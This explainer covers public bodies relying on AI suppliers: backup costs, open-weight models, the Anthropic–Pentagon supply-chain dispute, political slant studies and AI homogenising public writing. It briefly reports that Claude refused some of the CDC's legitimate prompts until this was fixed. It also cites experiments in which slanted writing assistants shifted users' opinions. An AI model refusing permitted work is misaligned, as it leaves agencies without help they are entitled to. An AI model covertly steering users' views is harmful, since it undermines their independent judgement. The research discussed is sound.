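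Suppose a second supplier costs a council £50,000 a year in fees, testing and staff training. If it prevents 87 hours of downtime a year, the council pays about £575 for each hour. If the first supplier is down only 0.1% of the time, or under nine hours a year, the cost rises to more than £5,700 an hour. An ambulance service might well pay that, but a planning department whose letters can wait a day probably should not. The calculation changes if the danger is a cut-off lasting months, as in the court's case. The second supplier then has to be outside the reach of the government that ordered the cut-off, and the buyer has to estimate the chance of an event with few precedents.

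Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that public bodies run several models in parallel, compare their answers to the same input, and design their systems so that changing supplier doesn't require a rebuild. Running two models on every letter roughly doubles the computing bill. Officials also have to read the letters on which the models disagree, though these may be the ones that should have a human reader. A cheaper option is to test the second model on a small sample each month and switch to it only when necessary.

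A council can switch suppliers only if it can take its data with it. From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act bars cloud companies from charging customers for switching. Britain has chosen a softer approach. According to Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026), its competition authority decided in March 2026 to accept voluntary commitments instead of opening the investigations of Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds that its own inquiry group had recommended. It did announce an investigation of Microsoft's business software. A council needs more than portable data to switch, because its instructions to the model, its connections to other software and its staff's habits all fit the old supplier. A new model may respond to the same instructions differently.

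### Public computers and open-weight models

Governments can also own the computers. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025, cost about £225 million. According to Milward, Microsoft alone has recently promised to invest about £23 billion in Britain, roughly a hundred times as much. Public computers on Isambard-AI's scale could keep essential services running in an emergency, but they could not replace the commercial cloud. Isambard-AI also runs on Nvidia chips, so a government that uses it instead of a cloud company still depends on a chip supplier. And if a ministry controls the only public computers, a court that rules against the government has a new reason to worry about losing access.

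Open-weight models are the strongest protection against a developer that withdraws its service. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run the model. Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy remotely, although its licence may carry conditions. A council can also keep the same version for as long as it might need to rerun old decisions.

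The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. This gap hardly matters for summarising planning objections, which older models can already do, but it matters much more for defending a hospital's network against attackers who may have a newer model.

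Running an open-weight model still costs money, because it needs chips, security and someone to fix it at any hour. A small council would probably rent space for the model in a commercial cloud, so it would still depend on a cloud provider, though it could move the same model to another one if it had to. It would also depend on a developer, possibly a Chinese one, to publish the next version. The copy it already has will still reflect that developer's choices about which subjects to avoid and how to discuss the rest.

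## Developers' rules inside government systems

A developer's choices can shape a council's work even when the service runs perfectly and nobody threatens to cut it off. Suppose a council asks a model to summarise 300 letters about a plan to house asylum seekers in a disused hotel. Some letters use the term "refugees" and others "illegal migrants". The summary has to use some term, and none would seem neutral to every resident. If the council has given no instructions, the wording depends largely on how the developer trained the model.

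### From a constitution to an answer

Some developers publish a statement of how their models should behave, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls a Model Spec. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic compares Claude's position on political questions to that of "a judge, a mediator, or a civil servant", and asks for balanced information and neutral wording. OpenAI tells its models to "assume an objective point of view". Few officials would object to either aim, but someone has to decide which questions are open to dispute and which words are neutral.

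OpenAI's "chain of command" puts its own rules first, then those of the organisation that builds a service on the model, then the user's. Anthropic lets organisations adjust many of Claude's defaults within limits, but lists a few things Claude must never do, such as help make biological weapons.

A written rule has no effect until a model is trained to follow it. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers described in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and further training makes answers like the chosen ones more likely. By the time a council uses the model, the rule is spread across billions of numbers, so nobody can simply delete it.

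Anthropic's commercial product has three layers of protection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026): training, safeguards that detect and sometimes stop harmful use, and a usage policy that customers accept. Customers add their own instructions to these.

| Layer | Who writes it | Can a government customer change it? |
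|---|---|---|
| Constitution or spec | Developer | No, though a large customer can press for changes |
| Post-training | Developer | Only through a special version, or extra training if the developer offers it |
| Safeguards around the model | Developer | Sometimes, by agreement |
| Usage policy | Developer | By negotiating the contract |
| Standing instructions (the system prompt) | Customer | Yes, within the developer's limits |
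| The request itself | Official | Yes |

In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. A rule that is sensible for the general public had unintentionally hindered a public health agency. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

### The claim about authority

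Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe normative centralisation as a shift of authority from elected officials to the people who write a model's rules, which happens if the government that buys the model cannot change those rules. A ministry may never notice the effect of a model's default wording in a summary, whereas it would know that somebody was putting pressure on it if it lost its supply of chips.

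A small effect can matter if it is consistent. Suppose a model's defaults change the recommendation in one case out of 50. A council that decides 200 cases a year would have four such cases and probably not notice. A ministry that decides a million would have 20,000, and they might all lean the same way. Human officials have leanings too, but those leanings differ, so some of the effects cancel out.

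### Do models differ by origin?

To test models' political leanings without asking for their opinions, Maarten Buyl and colleagues had nearly twenty models describe about 4,000 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. Models from different parts of the world favoured different kinds of figures, and the same model's ratings changed with the language. American models also differed from one another, particularly over figures associated with progressive values. These are average differences across thousands of descriptions, so they do not show how often a council's summaries would change.

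Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's refused 32%, while the models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. The gap concerns subjects that the Chinese government censors, so it would matter much more to a foreign ministry than to a local council managing parking.

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Respondents perceived about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. An accurate answer can still seem slanted if it pleases one party more than the other.

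A November 2025 test by Anthropic measured how evenly AI models handled matching requests from opposite political sides. Four of the five companies' models scored fairly close together: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97%, xAI's Grok 4 at 96%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at 95% and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 89%. Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic designed the test and used one of its own models as the grader, though Claude did not score highest.

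Developers have since replaced all these models. The studies give good reason to think that a model's origin affects what it will discuss and how, but none measured whether using the model changed officials' decisions.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the United States government openly fought with an AI developer over the developer's rules. The US Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War.

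American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed some uses that the commercial policy did not, including offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

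That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The company also believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that all the department's contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use".

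Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to the undisputed account that Anthropic's head of policy gave the court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers and none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it.

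Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some agencies. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed the formal designation, which was based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

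### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws with different definitions of a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the code on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add unwanted functions maliciously or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, add unwanted functions maliciously, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
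| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful, 25 September, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied it a hearing. She also found that Section 3252 covers covert sabotage and does not apply to a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company could not see the department's prompts, and could not change or switch off a model once the department had it. The government dropped that argument and said it feared a "poisoned" update instead. It also conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. The department remained free to choose another supplier. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank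 Check"* (2026) notes that the ruling made a temporary injunction from March permanent. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the government was expected to appeal.

The appeals court in Washington accepted that Anthropic might have good motives but held that they made no difference under the other law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude when it trained the model not to perform certain tasks. The majority also found that the contract dispute, not the company's public statements, had led to the ban. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate"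 should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. Otherwise, she reasoned, the government could blacklist any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction it disliked.

The two courts considered partly different kinds of developer control. Lin dealt mainly with the usage policy, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing on the department's systems. The appeals court dealt with training, which affects every answer. A public buyer can read and negotiate a usage policy, but it can find out what training has done only by testing the model.

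For now, the department can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies may still use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s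 Case Next?*).

Michael has not softened his position. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a blog's account of a CNBC interview on 20 November, quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two prohibitions in the court record. The government's actions have been less consistent than its statements. The same blog, citing CNBC, says that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, and news reports cited in Lin's ruling say that the National Security Agency began using the company's Mythos model in April.

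### Veto or refusal

The case against Anthropic is about accountability, because voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but not a company's board. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a serious concern in an emergency, when a commander cannot stop to negotiate. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy.

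Anthropic's defenders reply that a supplier knows how its product fails and should be able to say what the product is unfit for. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing by 17 former officials who had served under both parties. They warned that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might get it blacklisted.

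Refusals can also limit abuse. A government that wants to spy on its opponents has traditionally needed many people to help, and some of them may refuse. Anthropic makes this argument in its constitution and asks Claude to see itself as one of those "many hands". An AI system that did anything its government called lawful would remove this check, especially since the government's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful. But a refusal trained into a model differs from the refusals of a thousand clerks because a few people at the company that developed it chose it.

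Anthropic's power fell short of a veto because the Pentagon had other suppliers. Hegseth said so himself, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Anthropic's refusal was also a weak check on abuse, since a government can take a refused task to another company. One company's limits would amount to a veto only if its model were much better than the rest or if its competitors all adopted the same limits.

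Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that, whichever side is right, important value judgements are being made outside democratic procedures. An executive department and a company argued over surveillance and autonomous weapons in private emails about contract wording. Congress could settle much of the dispute by passing a law on either subject, which would apply regardless of which model the department bought.

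### What customers can change

The dispute is an imperfect example of authority passing to developers, because the government noticed the rules, objected to them and had a great deal of power over the company. Most public bodies are in a weaker position. A small council gets the standard product, without the looser terms that the Pentagon got with its own version of Claude.

Even so, a council can change a lot. It can tell the model which term to use for the people in the hotel, and Westwood and colleagues found that a simple instruction to be neutral made answers seem less slanted. But a council has to know that a default exists before it can override it. A simple test would be to take 50 old letters, reverse the politics of each and check whether the model's summaries become warmer or colder. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that customisation limits the problem, and expect the problem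 to be worst where officials lack the skills or authority to customise a model. An open-weight model allows deeper changes, though somebody in the government must then decide what the new rules should be.

Officials have depended on private software and consultants for decades. Consultants have values, they sometimes draft whole policies, and few firms publish anything as detailed as an AI model's constitution. But officials can question a consultant about a recommendation, and a consultancy rarely drafts routine letters for a hundred councils at once. With ordinary software, the legal line between a supplier's rules and a security threat is no longer clear. National Law Review suggests that, on the appeals court's reading, the government could blacklist a software company merely because it can cut off customers who do not pay.

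Governments also influence developers, but this does not remove the risk of relying on developers' rules. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Since 2023 China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Such pressure can bring a developer's rules closer to what its own government wants. If the developer sells the same model abroad, a ministry in Poland or Kenya may end up using a model that reflects the preferences of the US or Chinese government as well as the company's.

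### Public drafting of the rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried letting the public write a constitution, a method they called collective constitutional AI. They recruited about 1,000 Americans who roughly resembled the adult population. Using Polis, the tool from Taiwan's Uber consultation, participants proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI system should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into principles they could use in training. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic then used, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

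The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, reflected similar political views, and were rated equally helpful and harmless by people who tried them. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. The public's rules did not make the model worse, at least for a small model in 2023. The trial did not test whether citizens would trust a public body more for using a model trained this way.

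The organisers still made many of the decisions. They chose whom to invite, removed some statements, merged others and rewrote the results for training. They also left out statements on which the participants' two main opinion groups disagreed. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but the resulting constitution offers the least guidance on the most divisive questions, which might well include autonomous weapons. Anthropic could also still ignore the result, and it wrote its 2026 constitution itself.

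Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want different societies to hold separate exercises, since each society may reasonably want different rules. They also propose permanent citizens' assemblies on AI. Regulators would have to adopt an assembly's recommendations or explain publicly why they had not. Neither proposal resolves who counts as the public for a model that people use in a hundred countries, or what a developer should do when an assembly and an elected government disagree.

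A council could publish the standing instructions it gives its model, including what to call the people in the hotel, and let its elected councillors debate and vote on them. Councillors could decide only what the developer leaves open, but residents would know who was responsible for the wording.

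## How shared models make public argument more alike

A developer's choices also reach a council through its post. A council can publish the instructions it gives its own chatbot, but it has no say over the chatbots that helped residents write to it. If most residents use a few similar models, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect what they call belief homogenisation. Four different things can become more alike:

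- Wording: residents use the same phrases and sentence patterns.
- Ideas: they make the same points, so that every letter mentions traffic and none mentions the school crossing.
- Framings: they describe the problem in the same way, for instance as a matter of road safety and not of who can afford to live in the town.
- Opinions: they reach the same conclusion about the flats.

These kinds of similarity can occur separately. Three hundred letters could share their phrasing but split evenly for and against the flats, or oppose the flats unanimously for dozens of different reasons. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry mainly about framings, and they do not expect AI to convert everyone to one ideology. They draw on decades of research showing that newspapers and broadcasters changed people's minds only modestly but had more influence over which issues people thought about and what they saw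 as the problem.

### How post-training narrows a model's answers

After its first stage of training, a model can imitate a wide range of writers. Post-training then raises the probability of answers that people, or a scoring model that stands in for them, rate highly. In a standard version of the method, each answer's new probability is ideally its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 100%.

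Suppose that a model asked to object to the flats leads with traffic 50% of the time, loss of light 30% and the crossing 20%. If the factor is four for traffic and one for the other two, the shares become 80%, 12% and 8% after rescaling to total 100%. The crossing now leads about one letter in 12 instead of one in five, although nobody decided that it was unimportant.

The scoring model can also give one answer a higher score when people have no preference. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended questions. Scoring models' ratings matched human ratings noticeably less well on answers that people considered about equally good. Training on such scores could favour one good answer over another for no reason a reader would recognise.

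Vishakh Padmakumar and He He provided early evidence in 2024 that post-training affects how much a model makes people's writing alike. They had people write short argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Writing with InstructGPT made different people's essays more similar than writing alone did, but writing with GPT-3 did not. The added similarity came mainly from the sentences InstructGPT supplied, and the sentences people wrote themselves were about as varied as those in essays written alone.

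### Measuring how far apart texts are

A program can compare wording by counting shared phrases. To compare meaning, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. Distance is 1 minus similarity, and the average distance between all pairs of texts is a common measure of a collection's diversity.

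For example, three residents object to the flats. The first writes about the crossing, the second about loss of light and the third about the crowded doctor's surgery. The second then asks a chatbot to improve her letter, and it comes back as another letter about the crossing. With invented but realistic distances:

| Pair of letters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.30 | 0.12 |
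| First and third | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Second and third | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The average falls by almost a quarter, but the council cannot tell from it that the missing point was about light. The average would also fall somewhat if the chatbot had kept her point and only made her style more like the others'.

### One hundred requests to 25 models

Jiang and colleagues used this measure on a much larger scale. They selected 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot queries and had 25 models answer each one 50 times, with settings that encourage variety. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and one from OpenAI scored 0.81. A council that hires a second supplier in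 case of outages may therefore gain little variety in the answers it gets.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures look more dramatic than they are. Jiang and colleagues compared them only with the similarity between answers to different requests, which is about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, since both texts discuss the same subject in the same language and at a similar length. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the comparison with unrelated texts suggests.

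The critics also had a model label the ideas directly. When 15 newer models wrote 750 metaphors about time, 80% compared it to a river. But time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Neither study shows whether people would vary more, because neither has a human comparison group. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to recruit a small one online but gave up because they suspected that most of the answers came from chatbots.

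### AI text in public writing

Similar answers affect public debate only if people use them. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 21% of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterm elections. caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports an earlier poll of 1,892 people, weighted to represent registered voters. In that poll, 15% were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles and 62% for conversations with people they knew. Only a minority of people therefore turn to chatbots for political information, though some of the news articles may also contain AI-generated text.

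*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of running 186,000 online articles from the summer of 2025 through Pangram, the detector used on American court complaints. Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles as partly or wholly AI-generated. The share was 1.7% at papers with circulations above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. At the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal, Pangram flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces but only 0.7% of news articles. Many of the flagged opinion pieces were by prominent guests, including senators and chief executives. Some of the researchers work for Pangram's developer, although outside tests have also found that the detector rarely flags human writing.

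Politicians' texts show a similar trend. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues trained a detector on written statements from the UK Parliament and motions from the Swedish parliament (*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, 2026).

| Share of texts flagged | UK, 2021 | UK, early 2026 | Sweden, 2021–22 | Sweden, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a whole | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.03% | 6.5% |
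| In at least one paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% | 1.0% | 9.4% |

The early columns predate ChatGPT, so they give a rough idea of how often the detector is wrong. None of the texts disclosed any use of AI.

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) studied the websites, emails and social media posts of 12,977 US candidates from 2023 to 2025. Detectable AI content rose but stayed below 10% in every channel, and challengers produced more of it than incumbents. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found that the style of congressional press releases changed quickly between 2021 and 2025, as dashes became more frequent. The paper does not show that a model wrote any particular release.

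These studies measure how much public writing involves AI, not how varied the writing is. A newspaper could use a chatbot for a tenth of its articles and still print as many different arguments as before. The increased use of dashes is evidence that wording has converged, but an organization can use more of them in its press releases without changing its position.

### How readers see people who write with AI

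The best evidence on political writing comes from *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals. A model then used each person's rating, notes or full paragraph to write another version, and participants could edit the model's version. They edited only 23% of these versions and preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases, most often because they thought it expressed their opinion better.

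About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing which had been written with AI. They rated the AI-assisted writers as more alike on 22 of 29 measures, including confidence, emotion and apparent education. They also rated these writers as more extreme, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and more confident, by 7.8 points. People whose own writing had seemed hesitant changed most. A planning officer can then learn less about a writer from the confident tone of a letter, as well as from the effort behind it.

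Here the writers' apparent views became more uniform in some respects and also more extreme. Most writers said they did not want to look more extreme, but warning a new group about this effect did not make them edit more or choose the AI text less often.

### When the assistant takes a side

A writing assistant can also change what its users think. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to argue for one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant. The views they stated in a survey afterwards had also moved towards its position.

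To study how AI suggestions influence writing, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. The AI writing assistant typically offered a suggestion after a two-second pause, often before the writer had finished thinking. Writers then judged the suggestion instead of looking for a point of their own. Topics they saw in suggestions were more likely to appear in their essays, even when the researchers excluded text the writers had accepted directly. The writers felt in control because they could always edit the result.

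A 2026 follow-up by some of the same researchers extended the finding to other issues, including the death penalty. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that attitudes moved towards the assistant's position even among people who used none of its text, and that warnings before or after the task did not help. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* puts the shift at nearly half a point on a five-point scale. In a second experiment, with 1,097 people, the researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks beforehand, so they could compare each person's views before and after the task.

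These experiments show that a deliberately slanted assistant can move opinions, at least briefly, but ordinary chatbots may have less effect because most developers try to avoid open advocacy on such questions. A model can still affect ideas and framings without advocating anything. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which AI suggestions pulled people's writing towards Western norms. Indian participants, for instance, described their own festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms.

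Nobody has yet shown that AI has narrowed the range of opinions across a population. There is good evidence that models give similar answers, that AI text is spreading in public writing, and that slanted suggestions can change individual minds. Researchers still need a comparison over time. They could take public consultations on similar subjects from before and after 2022, count the distinct arguments in equal samples of letters, and check whether the number fell most where people used AI most. They would also need to survey people's opinions, because the range of arguments in letters can shrink even when opinions stay the same.

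### Condorcet's jury theorem

In their February draft, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues explain the danger of shared errors with a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose people vote on a question with a right answer, such as whether a bypass would reduce traffic in the town centre. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and they judge independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. As the number of voters grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right.

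With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the chance of a correct majority is the sum, for every k from 51 to 101, of:

C(101, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101 − k)

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(101, k) counts the ways to choose them. The sum is about 84%. The result changes when some voters copy a model:

| Voters who copy one model | Model right 55% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
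|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% |
| 11 | 73% | 93% |
| 51 | 55% | 90% |

The 73% is a weighted average of two cases, because the 11 copiers are either all right or all wrong. If the model is right, the other 90 voters need only 40 correct votes to complete a majority, which happens 98% of the time. If it is wrong, they need 51, which happens 42% of the time. Weighting these by the model's 55% chance of being right and 45% chance of being wrong gives 73%. Eleven votes matter this much because independent voters usually produce a narrow majority, with about 56 of the 101 right on average. Once 51 people copy the model, the other 50 can't change the outcome.

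If the model is right 90% of the time, copying it helps the group. But the group does best when only some people copy, because the independent voters can then sometimes outvote the copiers when the model is wrong.

Real voters are less independent than the theorem assumes, and most people who consult a chatbot do not copy its answer exactly. The theorem also covers only questions with a right answer. How much tax people should pay for a bypass is partly a question of values, and the harm from convergence on such questions would be that some people's interests go unmentioned. The March draft relies instead on the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who argues that including many different perspectives can help a group outperform experts. Her argument suits consultations better than the theorem does, because an agency needs to hear about a problem that only one letter reports, such as a faulty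 valve, more than it needs an accurate vote.

### Was public debate more varied before?

People shared sources of error long before chatbots. For decades, most American viewers got their television news from three networks, and local papers printed the same agency reports. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept this but say AI differs in two ways. People use it throughout the day, for work and personal decisions as well as news. Their conversations with it are also private, so competitors cannot challenge a slanted answer as they would a slanted front page.

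The point about privacy is only partly convincing. Anyone can ask a popular model a question and publish the answer, and researchers routinely do. But they can't see the answer a particular resident got, which may depend on how she phrased her question or on information stored about her.

Some convergence is useful. Letters that use the same terms are easier to compare, and a chatbot can help someone writing in a second language be understood. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues agree that some standardisation is good. AI could even make a council's consultation more varied overall. If a hundred people who would not otherwise have written send mostly generic letters, but three contain something new, the council learns more than it would have from the usual writers alone.

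Users can also ask for variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative prompts for metaphors, such as telling the model to avoid clichés or to play a poet known for startling images. Among answers that the labelling model could classify, the most effective prompts cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and more answers became impossible to classify. A developer could add such an instruction for everyone, which would help residents who never think to ask.

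Competition also gives developers a reason to make their models' output more varied, because a model that keeps proposing the same hypothesis is of little use to a scientist. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect this pressure to be weaker in government, law and other cautious settings, where customers often prefer safe, predictable language. Planning objections seem closer to these settings than to scientific research.

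### The Habermas Machine

Some researchers want AI to help people agree. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published a study of a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works with a small group as follows:

1. Each member writes down an opinion on a question, such as whether the voting age should be 16.
2. A language model drafts several possible group statements.
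3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system picks a winner by simulating an election among them.
4. Members criticise the winning statement, the system revises it, and they vote on the result.

Participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups also rose by about eight percentage points on average. The revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms instead of just repeating the majority's view. A repeat of the process with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population produced similar results.

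A final vote alone is weak evidence that such agreement is real, because participants in the study by Röttger and colleagues often endorsed AI text even though it gave readers an impression of them that they said they disliked. The agreement would be more convincing if people still agreed a month later, if they could explain the statement in their own words, and if a different model produced a similar statement from the same opinions. The statement should also settle the question, because people can all support one that is too vague to act on, as can happen on Polis.

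AI can also improve a discussion without changing anyone's position. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views, but their positions on the policy did not change. For a council, helping residents phrase their messages may be a safer use of AI than drafting a consensus, because residents who still disagree can say so in the consultation.

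If thousands of groups used the same AI mediator, they might all come to describe their problems in the terms that the model tends to use, even if each group reached an honest compromise. Organisers could check for this by giving the same opinions to several mediators, including human ones, and publishing any points that only some of them kept.

### Training for diversity

A developer can reward a model's answers both for their quality and for how much they differ from its other answers to the same request. Suppose an answer's score is its quality out of ten plus twice its average distance from the others. A letter about traffic with a quality of 8.0 and a distance of 0.12 scores 8.24. A letter about the crossing with a quality of 7.8 and a distance of 0.30 scores 8.40, so training now slightly favours the letter about the crossing.

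The weight on distance has to stay moderate. An irrelevant letter about parking at the beach might have a quality of 6.0 and a distance of 0.89. With a weight of two, it scores 7.78. With a weight of five, it scores 10.45 and beats the letter about the crossing, which scores 9.30.

In 2025 John Joon Young Chung and colleagues tried a related method on creative writing. They trained models to give more weight to good stories that differed from others written for the same prompt. The stories from their best small model were roughly as varied as a collection written by people, and close in quality to those from leading models of the time. This shows that post-training need not narrow a model's output as much as it usually does, at least for fiction. Nobody has shown that the same method would keep unusual points in political letters.

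Jiang and colleagues see training as one part of the solution, alongside prompts and other settings, because it works even for users who change nothing. But users may not welcome every correction. When Röttger and colleagues used a scoring model to choose drafts that stayed closer to the writer's actual position, the distortion decreased, but writers accepted the text less often.

Varied answers are also wrong for many public services. Two people who ask a council's chatbot about the same deadline should get the same date. If they ask what to say about proposed flats, the chatbot would ideally give them different suggestions, or ask what they have noticed on their own street. A model trained to vary its answers would have to tell these requests apart.

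## Whether personalised assistants harden beliefs

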